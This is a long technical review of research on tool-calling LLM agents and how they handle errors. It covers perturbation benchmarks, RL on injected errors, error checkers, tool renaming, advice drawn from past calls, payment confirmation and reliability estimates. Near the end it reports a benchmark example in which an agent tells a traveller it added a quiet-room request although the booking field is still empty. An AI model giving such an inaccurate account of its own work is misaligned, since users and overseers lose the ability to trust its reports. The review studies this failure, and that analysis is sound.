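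When a call fails at runtime, the model gets full credit if it makes a correct call after the error message and no credit otherwise. This is reasonable when a lookup times out. But one of the error messages is for invalid or expired credentials, and another is for exceeding the limit on calls per minute. An agent that tells the user the credentials have expired, instead of making another call, gets no credit.

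In Zhou and colleagues' figures, the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini varies widely with the kind of runtime fault, although they write that this matters little compared with the choice of model. The model was right in 7% of cases after a rate-limit error and 10% after an authentication error, but in 52–67% after the other four faults. Excluding the rate-limit and authentication errors reduces its drop in accuracy from 28 points to 10.

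Most of the tests with duplicate and misleading tools leave out some of the 199 tasks in the clean baseline, so part of the loss may come from the difference in tasks.

### Training on perturbed tasks

ToolRL is a public recipe that trains Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on about 4,000 clean examples and rewards correct formats, tool names and arguments. Zhou and colleagues kept the code and replaced the examples with 3,905 perturbed ones, split evenly among the first three groups. They left out runtime faults to test whether any benefit would carry over to them. The table gives accuracy before RL, after ToolRL's clean training, and after perturbed training.

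| Test | Original model (%) | Clean RL (%) | Perturbed RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 60.8 | 63.8 | 64.3 |
| Noisy text | 59.4 | 61.8 | 63.4 |
| Duplicate and related tools | 41.3 | 49.5 | 49.6 |
| Misleading tool metadata | 16.2 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Runtime faults | 37.1 | 32.3 | 41.2 |
| All perturbed cases | 39.0 | 40.4 | 46.3 |

Training on perturbed examples raised accuracy on all perturbed cases from 40.4% to 46.3% without lowering it on clean ones. That is about 206 more correct answers, including 106 on cases with runtime faults and 86 on cases with misleading metadata. A version trained on half clean and half perturbed examples did almost as well, with 46.1% on perturbed cases and 65.8% on clean ones.

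The gain with runtime faults is the most surprising result, since the training contained none. These faults lowered accuracy by 31.5 points after clean RL and by 23.1 after perturbed RL, but they lowered the original model's accuracy by only 23.7. Clean RL had made the model worse at dealing with runtime faults, and much of the benefit of perturbed RL was avoiding that damage. When runtime faults occur, the perturbed model is 9 points more accurate than the clean one but only 4 points more accurate than the original.

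Duplicate tools accounted for much of the perturbed training data, but training on them brought no improvement over clean RL. Zhou and colleagues think a model of this size may be unable to tell such tools apart. MUA-RL-32B, one of the 32B models tested, lost no accuracy when given duplicate tools.

The training and test perturbations for misleading metadata follow the same patterns. In some of these patterns, the misleading tool always has a suffix such as "_Fast" or "_Budget", so the model could learn to avoid the suffix without reading the descriptions.

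Zhou and colleagues ran a control experiment to measure how much of the improvement depends on training on the kind of perturbation used in the test. They trained two more models, each on 1,881 perturbed examples repeated to make up 3,905. The first was trained only on noisy text and duplicate tools. It scored 23.0% on misleading metadata, compared with 18.8% for the clean model, so training on other kinds of perturbation added 4.2 points (95% range 1.6 to 6.8). The second was also trained on misleading metadata and scored 30.3%, which is 7.3 points higher than the first.

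The 7.3-point difference comes from the fairer comparison, because both models had training sets of the same size and the same number of updates. Zhou and colleagues used a published clean model and did not retrain it. Each result also comes from a single training run, and the stated range covers only variation from the choice of test cases.

### Fewer give-ups, more wrong calls

After an error message, the clean model often gave up. In one case, it requested a customer's bank balance with the correct token, and when the call timed out, it asked the customer for the token again.

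Zhou and colleagues counted 808 failures for the clean model in the 1,194 cases with runtime faults and 702 for the perturbed one, and sorted them by whether the model had made a second call. Multiplying these totals by the published shares gives approximate numbers:

| After the error message | Clean RL | Perturbed RL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No call | 380 | 240 | −140 |
| Wrong call | 428 | 462 | +34 |
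| Correct call | 386 | 492 | +106 |

Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to a greater readiness to retry. The counts fit that explanation, but if the additional calls all replaced give-ups, about one in four was wrong. Retrying is worthwhile at that error rate for a ticket search, but not for a payment.

The benefit also varies by fault:

| Runtime fault | Original model (%) | Clean RL (%) | Perturbed RL (%) |
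|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 54.3 | 47.7 | 54.8 |
| Rate limit | 19.1 | 7.0 | 19.1 |
| Authentication error | 19.6 | 10.6 | 21.6 |
| Server error | 39.7 | 33.7 | 47.2 |
| Malformed response | 54.3 | 56.8 | 59.3 |
| Schema error | 35.7 | 38.2 | 45.2 |

The perturbed model beat both other models most clearly on server and schema errors. On timeouts and rate limits, it only matched the original model.

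All of these faults disappear after one call. When Zhou and colleagues made the timeout recur up to three times, the clean model's accuracy dropped from 47.7% to 14.6%. They don't report this test for the perturbed model, so it might also stop retrying at the second error. There is also no case in which the tool stays down and the agent should stop.

A model trained by supervised fine-tuning on clean examples did far worse than either RL model. It solved 60% of the clean tasks but only about 2% of those with runtime faults. Lv and colleagues found the same weakness after training on clean dialogues, and their Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning corrected it with examples of error messages. In this study, GRPO preserved some ability to handle faults without such examples.

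### Practising on the model's own failures

In AgentRobustBench, the researchers choose the perturbations before training begins. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* describes a method that takes its errors from the model during training:

1. **Ordinary attempts.** The model makes eight attempts at a request, and the program updates it with standard GRPO. The reward covers format, length and correctness. Half of the correctness score depends on choosing the right tool and half on how closely the arguments match a reference call.
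2. **Catching failures.** The program picks out every attempt with an invalid format or an imperfect correctness score. If the agent charged $20,140 instead of $201.40, the comparison with the reference call would catch it.
3. **Adding an error message.** Format errors get a standard message like those from a parser. For other errors, a second model sees both the wrong call and the right one and writes a short message in the style of a real system.
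4. **Trying again.** The program stores the conversation, the failed call and the message as a new prompt. Once enough prompts have accumulated, it takes the newest first and has the current model make several attempts to recover from each.
5. **Learning from the recoveries.** The program scores these attempts and computes their advantages within their own group.

The method is named for the split into several recovery attempts, which can also provide a training signal when the original attempts don't. If all eight original attempts charge $20,140, standard GRPO gets no signal from them, but after a message that the amount exceeds the bill, some of the new attempts may be right and others wrong. Because the failed call is now part of the prompt, rewarding a successful recovery doesn't reinforce that call.

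The training set had only 630 examples, filtered from about 2,000 artificial dialogues. The table shows results on the multi-turn section of BFCL version 4. "Fixed message" means every error produced the same general request to check the format, function name and arguments.

| Model | Original (%) | GRPO (%) | Fission, fixed message (%) | Fission, specific message (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.80 | 17.12 | 17.75 | 20.38 |
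| Qwen3-4B | 19.37 | 36.38 | 37.25 | 40.87 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.75 | 42.75 | 44.00 | 46.75 |

For Qwen3-8B, the 4-point gain over GRPO is 32 of 800 dialogues. The usual formula for sampling error gives a 95% range of about −1 to +9 points, so this result alone could be chance. Similar gains in the two smaller models make that less likely. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't use failed calls in this way, reached 44.9% with the 8B model, less than 2 points below Fission-GRPO.

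Extra training doesn't explain Fission-GRPO's advantage over standard GRPO. With 432 updates each, Fission-GRPO scored 46.75% and standard GRPO scored 41.75%. With 312 each, they scored 46.12% and 43.75%. The 8B model trained with Fission-GRPO also scored 2.5 to 12 points higher than its GRPO counterpart on all five parts of tau-bench and tau²-bench that the researchers tried.

Some of the improvement comes from better recovery. Among dialogues in which the 8B model made at least one error, the share it still completed was 5.7 points higher than with GRPO. Its rate of success without any error rose by 1.75 points. The two models made errors in different dialogues, though, so their recovery rates weren't measured on the same situations.

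Most of the gain depends on the specific messages. Repeated practice with a fixed message added 0.6 to 1.3 points, and the specific messages added another 2.6 to 3.6. The model that writes them has access to the right answer, and the researchers tried to keep it from revealing that answer. Two human raters judged that 96 of 100 messages did not reveal it. Yet the paper's example of an acceptable message, that a parameter "expects value OPEN", gives the agent the exact value to write.

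The messages also make silent errors explicit, as in the dialogues by Crouse and colleagues, so the agent gets no practice at noticing them.

### Do fixed error datasets go stale?

The Fission-GRPO paper argues that a fixed set of errors soon stops matching the ones the model makes. Early in training, for instance, the support agent might often leave out a customer's ID. Once it has learned to include the ID, its remaining errors might be wrong amounts, and more examples of missing IDs would teach it little. On-policy data would change along with the model's errors, because the current model generates it.

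The argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it directly, because none of the models in its experiments were trained with the same method on a fixed set of errors. The "fixed message" version also uses fresh errors and keeps only the message the same. Two other tool-calling models in the paper, ToolACE-2-8B and BitAgent-8B, scored 37.0% and 37.8%, but they differ from Qwen3-8B in much more than how fresh their training errors were.

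The closest experiment varied how often the model practised recoveries. Scores held up at short and moderate intervals and fell when practice became rare. But rarer practice also meant fewer corrective updates. The number of ordinary updates stayed at 234, while the total fell from 432 with at least three steps between practice sessions to 312 with at least six. The program always took the newest errors first, so even a model that practised rarely didn't train on very old ones.

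A direct test would be to train two models for the same number of updates, one only on errors saved from the start of training and the other on new errors, with messages written the same way for both. If the second model did better, and the difference grew as training went on, the saved errors would have gone stale.

The control experiment by Zhou and colleagues offers indirect support, since training on the same kind of perturbation helped more than training on other kinds. However, the experiment compared types of perturbation, not older and newer errors from one model. Both models trained on perturbed examples improved, so a fixed dataset can still be useful.

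*ReGRPO* (2026) instead trains on prepared corrections. It collects failed actions, has GPT-4o explain each failure, and attaches the corrected action. *ReGRPO* argues that using failures only as negative examples can worsen the mismatch between the training data and the model, and that written corrections give the agent something to learn from at the outset. The two approaches could be combined by first training a model that almost never recovers from errors on prepared corrections, then training it on its own errors.

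### Scripted errors with reinforcement learning

Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger*, used a fixed set of errors but let the model find its own way of repairing them. They began with correct dialogues and broke one call in each by:

- swapping it with the call from the next step
- repeating a call that wasn't needed
- replacing the tool with another one
- corrupting an argument.

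A language model wrote the tool's error message and a short diagnosis, or "reflection", and two people spent 18 days editing the diagnoses. About 5,000 dialogues were used for training and 1,000 for testing. The model being trained was given the dialogue up to the error message and made four attempts to continue it, each of which had to contain a diagnosis followed by a corrected call.

The reward compares the diagnosis, the call and any final message with the reference. The call counts only if the tool and every argument match. That would leave many groups with four scores near zero, so an attempt that scores very low instead gets partial credit for resembling the reference text. This gives GRPO differences to learn from, but they may not be the ones that matter, because the text of a call that charges 20140 closely resembles that of one that charges 201.40. Su and colleagues also discard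 groups whose rewards barely differ, which keeps the formula from magnifying the smallest differences.

Their results on BFCL's version 3 multi-turn section are averages over three runs:

| Model | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.12 | 7.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.00 | 14.88 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.25 | 20.75 |

Su and colleagues report these gains as relative increases of 39%, 35% and 28%, which makes the two extra points for Llama look like the largest improvement. Dialogues with a missing function improved least, by 0.5 to 2 points. None of the four scripted errors involves a missing tool.

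The study doesn't include a model that had the same RL on error-free dialogues. The three RL methods it compares on Qwen2.5-7B scored between 13.25% and 14.88%, but all three used the broken calls. The gains could therefore come from general practice in writing exact tool calls. In the Fission-GRPO experiments, clean RL accounted for most of Qwen3-8B's improvement.

Su and colleagues did compare RL with other ways of using the errors, on their own test of repairs. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B produced at least one correct repair.

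| Method | One attempt (%) | Three attempts (%) | Five attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.7 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 1.5 | 9.3 | 12.6 |
| SFT | 3.2 | 12.4 | 16.9 |
| RL | 4.7 | 20.5 | 26.4 |

RL did much better than SFT over five attempts, but scored only 1.5 points higher on the first, which is within the sampling error for 1,000 cases. The first attempt is what matters when a wrong call has consequences. For example, five attempts at a payment are useful only if something other than the payment system can identify the correct one.

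The scores are so low that the test probably requires more than a sensible repair. GPT-4.1-mini scored 3.1% on its first attempt and GPT-4o-mini 6.1%, whereas GPT-4o corrected most injected errors in CriticTool. The trained models had practised on the same four kinds of error in the same format, so their lead over OpenAI's models is weak evidence of better recovery in general.

### When tools fail during training

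AgentRobustBench's training leaves out runtime faults, and both methods that start from failed calls simulate a tool's response to the agent's own mistake. Wu and colleagues instead made correct calls fail at random while training their 3B trip-planning model. A tool had a probability between 0% and 10% of returning a message that it was not available.

Models trained with failure rates up to 5% performed about equally well. At 10%, learning became slower and less steady, and the final success rate fell clearly. Trips in this benchmark take many calls. If a plan needs nine, at least one call fails in 37% of attempts at a 5% failure rate and in 61% at a 10% rate.

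Wu and colleagues attribute the decline to a lack of successful attempts to learn from. Random faults can also distort the comparison between attempts in a group. An agent may plan well but have its flight search fail because of a fault, while a worse plan in the same group runs without faults and scores higher. GRPO then makes the good plan less likely. Giving every attempt in a group the same faults would remove this source of noise, though Wu and colleagues did not try it.

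The 10% figure isn't a general limit. In Bench2Robust, RL with much more frequent faults left fault-free accuracy almost unchanged, but the prompt included an instruction to retry. Nothing in Wu and colleagues' message indicates that the fault is temporary, so an agent that takes it literally will stop using a tool that would probably have worked on the next call.

They also tested all their models with tools that never failed. The experiment therefore measures how much training with faults lowers performance when tools work. It does not show whether the model trained with a 5% failure rate would handle a broken flight search better than the one trained without faults.

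## Reducing errors without retraining the agent

Developers can also reduce errors without retraining the model. They can have a second model check its tool calls, rename the tools, improve their descriptions, attach notes from earlier calls, or require customers to confirm payments. Training on injected errors is worthwhile only if it reduces errors more than these measures do, or reduces them further when combined with these measures.

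### A checker trained on injected errors

Hamad and colleagues used injected errors to train a checker, ToolCritic, and left the agent unchanged. They started with correct conversations from the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, which covers tasks such as booking buses, and used 40 of its tools. For each of their eight error types, they wrote five to seven examples by hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then inserted one error into each of 300 dialogues per type, 2,400 in all, and explained how to spot each error. Claude tended to put errors in early turns, so a program chose a turn at random and named it in the prompt.

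The researchers checked ten dialogues per type and revised the prompt if more than one was wrong. They conclude that at most 10% of the labels are wrong, but ten dialogues are too few to show this. If 20% of the dialogues of one type were wrong, that type would still pass the check 38% of the time.

ToolCritic is a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned on 3,600 dialogues, half of them correct. On new dialogues, it caught about 90% of the injected errors, and about 80% of its alarms were justified. The share of justified alarms would be lower for an agent that rarely makes mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that one test turn in 15 contained an error. ToolCritic would then have raised a false alarm on 1.6% of correct turns. At the same rates, only 36% of its alarms would be justified for an agent that errs in one turn in 100.

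The next test used errors that agents made themselves. When ToolCritic flagged a response, the agent got one chance to revise it. A dialogue counted as a success if the agent made every necessary call correctly and made no unnecessary call that changed anything.

| Agent | No feedback (%) | Agent reviews itself (%) | ToolCritic names the error type (%) | ToolCritic also explains the error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
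| Claude 3 Sonnet | 14.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 27.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 7.4 | 6.3 | 8.2 | 10.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 10.2 |

Claude gained almost 14 points, more than half of them from the explanations. The Llama row is of very little use because each figure averages two runs and the stated spread equals the average, which means that one run completed no dialogues. The agents also received a correct history before each turn, so the test doesn't show whether an uncaught error would have disrupted the rest of a conversation.

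The researchers then read 100 of Claude's dialogues. The percentages they reported are consistent with 45 assessed turns. On that count, ToolCritic's full feedback led Claude to correct 12 wrong responses and make 3 correct ones wrong, and ToolCritic missed 5 errors. It therefore caught 12 of 17 real errors (71%), compared with 90% of the injected ones. Real errors may be harder to spot than the injected ones, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote, but 17 cases is a very small sample.

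For payments, the timing of the check is a bigger problem. ToolCritic reviews the call together with its result, so the tool has already run. In one example, a user mentions an evening class and the agent sets an alarm without asking. ToolCritic flags this, and the agent revises its reply to ask whether the user would like an alarm, although one is already set. If the agent had charged $20,140, the same kind of correction would improve its message to the customer but wouldn't refund the money. To prevent the charge, a developer would have to run the check before the call.

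None of ToolCritic's eight error types covers a fault in the tool itself. Hamad and colleagues don't claim that ToolCritic works with tools outside its training data, so an operator who adds a tool may have to retrain the checker.

### Renaming tools to suit the model

Small models sometimes invent a tool name because it follows a pattern common in their training data. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes PA-Tool, which renames tools and arguments to fit such patterns.

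For each tool or argument, a program shows the model the description and asks it 32 times for a name. It then counts how many of the other suggestions closely resemble each suggestion *s*ᵢ:

φ(*s*ᵢ) = the number of *j* ≠ *i* for which *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ) ≤ 0.2ℓ

Here *d* is the Levenshtein distance and ℓ is the length of the longest suggestion. The name with the highest count becomes the tool's new name. For example, `Figlet`, a tool that turns text into ASCII lettering, became `ascii_converter`. The software keeps a table linking the new names to the old ones, so the tools themselves don't change.

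Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini sort the selection errors of Llama-3.1-8B on MetaTool, a benchmark with 199 tools, before and after renaming.

| Error | What the model does | Change after renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Schema misalignment | Invents a plausible tool | −80.0% |
| Functional confusion | Chooses a real tool with a similar function | −24.0% |
| Context understanding | Chooses an unrelated real tool | −18.8% |

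The two smaller reductions are more valuable than the largest one, which was in invented tool names, because constrained decoding can rule those out completely. The smaller reductions were in calls to real but wrong tools, which usually return no error message. The largest reduction also shrank in a more realistic test. On tau-bench's retail tasks, invented names fell only from 115 to 98, and the share of completed tasks rose from 9.7% to 11.1%.

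Some of the benefit comes simply from better names. Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly among similar tools 61.5% of the time with the original names, 69.3% with names written by two human annotators, 69.6% with names chosen by a Qwen model and 70.4% with its own. Its own names helped more when no tool was suitable and it had to say so. It scored 66.0% with them, 54.1% with Qwen's names and 53.5% with the originals.

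Lee and colleagues also compared renaming with fine-tuning the same model on about 2,500 correct examples from MetaTool. Renaming did better in four of five tests, including requests that no tool could serve (67% against 57%) and a second benchmark, RoTBench (69% against 61%). Doubling the training data brought little further improvement. The training data contained no injected errors, so the comparison doesn't show whether including them would have helped more.

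Renaming does little for arguments. On RoTBench, it raised how often Llama-3.1-8B identified the right arguments from 17.1% to 18.1%, a difference of one case out of 105. It would not prevent the $20,140 payment, because the tool and argument names were already right. Larger models also benefit less on average. After renaming, Llama-3.3-70B chose the right tool slightly less often on RoTBench's single-turn tasks, though more often on its multi-turn ones.

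### Notes from earlier calls

A deployed agent leaves a record of calls that worked and calls that failed. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Tool Use in Agents via Experience-Driven Adaptive Guidance*, turn that record into written advice for each tool. Their system, ExpG, works in three steps:

1. A language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about each past call, such as whether the tool was suitable and whether the argument values fit the conversation. It also explains what went wrong.
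2. The program groups calls with the same ten answers and picks examples from as many groups as possible. A second model condenses them into at most 200 words on what the tool does, what works and what to avoid.
3. The program adds this advice to the tool's description. The advice is normally optional, but becomes binding if a tool has enough recorded calls and at least 80% of them failed in the same way.

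The table shows average success over three runs for Qwen3-8B.

| Method | MetaTool (%) | API-Bank (%) | BFCL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 83.9 | 58.3 |
| Sample calls in the prompt | 79.8 | 82.6 | 59.3 |
| Rewritten tool descriptions | 77.3 | 85.0 | 60.3 |
| General-purpose memory | 75.5 | 86.1 | 64.9 |
| ExpG | 84.9 | 87.9 | 67.0 |

On BFCL, a general-purpose memory achieved about three quarters of ExpG's gain. The advice doesn't only help weak models, since the larger models benefited too. Qwen3-235B, for example, rose from 71.2% to 78.5% on BFCL.

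These results come from favourable conditions. The 461 BFCL test tasks were selected so that every tool also appears in other tasks from which ExpG can learn. For tools that couldn't run, the evaluating model received the benchmark's correct answer instead of a tool response, and a deployed system would not have that answer. The evaluator, Qwen3-max, was also much stronger than the agent, Qwen3-8B. When Qwen3-8B evaluated the calls and wrote the advice itself, the gain on BFCL fell from 8.7 points to 3.9.

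ExpG can uncover some silent errors after the fact. One hospital tool repeatedly returned no appointments, even when the agent entered the right name and date. The advice ExpG produced is to treat an empty result from that tool as inconclusive. Similarly, a review of past payments could reveal that an agent had entered 20140 for $201.40. A note to enter amounts in dollars might then prevent the next overcharge, although the first customer would already have paid too much.

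Wang and colleagues describe four situations in which the method fails:

- **No relevant experience.** If the agent has never used a tool correctly, there is no successful call to learn from.
- **A misunderstanding of the user.** An agent edited a ticket successfully but put in different shipping information from what the user had in mind.
- **The wrong diagnosis.** A tool's schema asked for a device ID in a field where the tool accepted only a name. ExpG blamed the agent for entering the wrong device.
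- **Too broad a rule.** In every earlier success, the doctor's name began with "Dr.", so the advice was to always add the title. The agent then added it to a doctor whom the system listed without one, and the call failed.

The last two failures show how notes can cause new errors. Making all the advice binding lowered the BFCL score by almost 4 points compared with the usual mix of optional and binding advice.

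*Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) also draws rules from successful and failed runs, but uses them to rewrite the tool description itself. In Bench2Robust, a runtime memory of substitute tools and retry rules helped a small model more than reinforcement learning alone.

### Descriptions, examples and error messages

Many improvements to a tool need no record of past calls. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* (September 2025) advises developers to describe a tool as they would to a new colleague and to name an argument `user_id` instead of `user`. When Claude kept needlessly adding "2025" to its web searches, Anthropic's engineers improved its behaviour by rewriting the tool's description. The article's charts compare whole sets of tools before and after such changes, so they don't show how much each piece of advice contributes. *From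 Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a study of tools offered through the Model Context Protocol, warns that finding a flaw in a description is easier than fixing it in a way that reliably helps.

The engineers also suggest combining calls that usually follow one another. If one tool returned a customer's tickets with their details, the support agent would no longer have to copy a ticket number between two calls.

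They also found that Claude made fewer mistakes when tools replaced long random identifiers with meaningful names or simple numbers. Short numbers have a drawback, because a mistyped one is more likely to match another customer. The software can avoid this by numbering only the current customer's tickets, so that "ticket 2" can never refer to another customer's repair.

For failed calls, Anthropic recommends error messages that explain how to fix the input. "The customer ID must be text, such as C-1182" is more useful than "Bad request". But better messages can't help with silent errors such as the $20,140 payment.

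Sample calls can prevent some of those silent errors. A schema can require a number without making clear whether it means dollars or cents, but a sample call with a `payment_amount` of 201.40 shows that the amount is in dollars. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from November 2025, reports that sample calls raised accuracy on complicated arguments from 72% to 90% in internal tests. The company gives no details of the model or the tasks. Bandlamudi and colleagues had found a similar benefit with older models.

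The same announcement describes a search tool that loads tool descriptions only when the agent needs them. With large collections of tools, it raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Search would do little for a support agent with only four tools. It also adds a way to fail, because an agent can't call a tool that the search doesn't find.

Anthropic also lets Claude write a short program that makes several tool calls and passes values between them, so the model doesn't have to retype an identifier at each step. But if the model enters the wrong customer ID at the start, the program will pass the wrong ticket to later calls.

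A better tool interface can't supply details missing from the user's request. Anthropic's documentation recommends Claude Opus 4.8 for ambiguous requests because it asks for clarification when needed, and warns that the smaller Haiku models may fill in missing arguments themselves.

### Confirmation before a payment

Neither the schema nor the payment system can verify that the amount is what the customer meant to pay, so the software can hold the call and ask her to approve it before charging her card. In one of the bus dialogues that Hamad and colleagues used, the assistant repeats the route, date, time and number of tickets, and completes the purchase only after the customer agrees.

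The software should write the confirmation question instead of the model. A model that confuses dollars with cents might ask the user to approve $201.40 and then send 20140 to a tool that expects dollars. If the software takes the amount from the pending call and shows it in the tool's unit, the user sees $20,140.00. The software should also block the call until the user answers, because a model that is only instructed to ask may not do so.

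Requiring approval for every ticket search would be a nuisance, so developers need a way to identify which calls need it. Anthropic points to annotations in the Model Context Protocol that mark tools as making destructive changes. A developer could require approval for every tool marked this way, but this relies on the tool's supplier labelling it honestly.

Whether an agent should ask the customer to confirm a call depends on how often its calls are wrong. Let *e* be the share of calls that are wrong, *c* the share of those the customer notices, *W* the harm from a wrong call and *K* the nuisance of one question. Asking is worthwhile on average if *ecW* > *K*. If customers notice 80% of wrong amounts and a wrong payment is 50 times as bad as a question, the agent should ask when more than 2.5% of payments are wrong. If a wrong payment is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.13%.

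Customers can catch only the errors they recognise, and few would notice two swapped digits in an internal ticket number, so the approval question should include the name on the account and a description of the repair. People who have to approve too many harmless actions may stop reading the questions. Approval also doesn't stop the agent from charging twice after a timeout, so the payment system still has to detect repeated charges.

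### Cost, updates and access to the model

| Measure | Preparation | Cost in use | When a tool changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolCritic | 4,800 dialogues and full fine-tuning of an 8B model | One extra model run per turn, and another after each alarm | The checker may need new training |
| PA-Tool | 8 to 16 seconds for a whole benchmark's tools | Almost none | The developer generates new names |
| ExpG | A record of past calls | Longer prompts, plus $0.0018 and 2.5 seconds for each call it reviews | Old advice may mislead until new calls replace it |
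| Descriptions and examples | Mostly writing and testing | Longer prompts | The developer edits the text |
| Confirmation | A change to the software | An extra step for the customer | Usually nothing |
| Training on injected errors | Hundreds to tens of thousands of dialogues, and a training run | None | The model may need new training |

Only the measure in the last row requires access to the agent's weights or a provider that offers fine-tuning. The others also work with a closed model, although PA-Tool needs the model to generate many suggestions.

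Text in the prompt is easy to change, but it adds tokens to every request. A simple example call takes 20 to 50 tokens and a complicated one 100 to 200, according to estimates from LiteLLM, a software library for calling models from different providers. Three complicated examples for each of 50 tools would add 15,000 to 30,000 tokens. ExpG's advice could add another 10,000 words. Loading descriptions on demand avoids most of this, and Wang and colleagues suggest writing the advice once and reusing it.

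### When retraining is the better choice

An agent needs some ability to benefit from advice. ToolCritic's full feedback helped Claude 3 Sonnet about four times as much as Mistral Large 2, which was already worse at the task. Wang and colleagues also tried ExpG on a harder benchmark, where Qwen3-32B gained 3 points, but limited ability and short context windows held back smaller models.

Training can raise that basic ability. In the Fission-GRPO experiments, Qwen3-8B gained 18 points on BFCL's multi-turn section, whereas ExpG added 9 points on a different, easier selection of BFCL tasks. But ordinary reinforcement learning accounted for 14 of the 18 points, so the case for retraining a small model is much stronger than the case for injecting errors during training.

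Training on injected errors matters more if the developer has to fine-tune the agent anyway, perhaps to run it on a phone or keep customer data in-house. Lv and colleagues found that a model trained only on clean dialogues can learn to ignore error messages, and that adding altered dialogues largely prevents this. Without the altered dialogues, the model might also ignore written advice.

Retraining can also be cheaper for a busy service with stable tools. If longer prompts cost half a cent more per request, a $5,000 training run that replaces them pays for itself after a million requests. If the tools change every month and each change requires retraining, the service needs a million requests a month to break even.

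A developer can train an agent on injected errors before it has any customers, whereas ExpG learns about an overcharge only after someone has paid it. For payments, a developer could train the model on simulated mistakes and still ask the customer to approve the amount. To measure what the training adds, the developer would have to give the original and trained models the same clear schemas, examples and confirmation step, then count the wrong payments that still go through with each.

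## Whether benchmark gains carry over to deployment

A company could test whether training on injected errors helps its own customers by training two copies of a model on equal amounts of data, with injected errors in only one copy's data. It would then run both copies in the same support agent, randomly assign each new customer to one, and count the wrong charges, duplicate tickets and customers turned away for no reason under each copy.

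The training studies described so far measured their gains only on benchmarks, mostly with simulated tools or users, so their evidence about deployment is indirect.

### What a live test would require

A live test has to count outcomes, not error messages, because an overcharge can go through as a confirmed payment of $20,140 without producing an error. The company would have to compare charges with invoices and wait for complaints, since some customers notice an overcharge only on their next card statement.

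The comparison would also need a lot of traffic. Suppose the agent gets 1% of payments wrong and the training halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about 4,700 payments per model. If the agent starts at 0.1%, the company needs about 47,000. A busy service could manage this, but a small one would have to measure more frequent problems instead, such as needless transfers to a human.

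*Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (Catovic, 2026) describes a live test with part of this design. The company Funnel randomly assigned each new task given to Reef, its internal agent for working with its business data, to either GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, or Claude Opus 4.8. GLM was faster per model call (7.8 seconds versus 18.1) but made more tool calls per task (19 versus 11 on average) and took 14% longer overall.

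GLM sent the same database query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another. In one of them, the tool returned only a preview of 20 rows, and the model kept repeating the query to get the rest. Every call succeeded, so there was no error message. Most training on injected errors wouldn't address this, because the agent practises changing its approach after a failure. Bench2Robust's penalty for repeating a call might help, and a software limit on repeated calls would also help.

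The test compared two different models, not one model with and without injected errors. Catovic gives no success rates, so the test doesn't show which model did the work better. The repeated queries wasted time and money but changed no records. Catovic puts much of the blame on the surrounding system, since some of the agent's saved instructions named tables that didn't exist. Opus worked despite most of these faults, so a company can have such faults for months and discover them only when it changes models.

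### How small error rates add up

An agent that rarely makes a mistake can still fail many long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability *s*, independently of the others, the agent completes *n* steps with probability *s*^*n*. With a 98% chance of success at each step, it would complete a 20-step task about 67% of the time.

This assumes that every error is fatal. If the agent repairs a share *r* of its errors, the probability becomes (1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*))^*n*:

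| Errors repaired | Success over 20 steps at 98% per step | Success over 20 steps at 96% per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 44% |
| 50% | 82% | 67% |
| 80% | 92% | 85% |
| 95% | 98% | 96% |

Repairing half of all errors reduces the number left uncorrected by as much as making half as many. Training that taught an agent to repair half of its errors but doubled the number it made would therefore leave just as many uncorrected as before.

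Silent errors limit what recovery can achieve. If only a share *v* of errors produce an error message, and the agent repairs none of the others, *vr* replaces *r* in the formula. An agent that gets 98% of steps right at first and repairs every error that produces a message would still complete only 82% of 20-step tasks if half of its errors were silent.

The steps in a real task aren't independent. For example, a wrong customer ID at the first step causes errors in the later steps that depend on it. Some tasks are also much harder than others. Estimating reliability therefore requires running the agent on the same task repeatedly.

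### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a benchmark of 507 business tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. A simulated user supplies details when the agent asks for them. Every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the records, and at the end a program compares the database with the expected result. The agent may complete the task in any way, but it fails if it misses an update or makes an extra one. In one example, an agent tells a traveller that it has added a request for a quiet room, although the field in the booking is still empty.

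Each model attempts every task 20 times. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 18 models. Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* adds Claude Opus 5.5 and counts of tasks, which let readers divide the 507 tasks into those a model completed never, sometimes, or in all 20 attempts.

| Model | Average success (%) | Never | Sometimes | Always |
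|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4 | 31 | 408 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7 | 54 | 415 | 38 |
| Qwen3.8-27B after RL | 60.8 | 61 | 339 | 107 |

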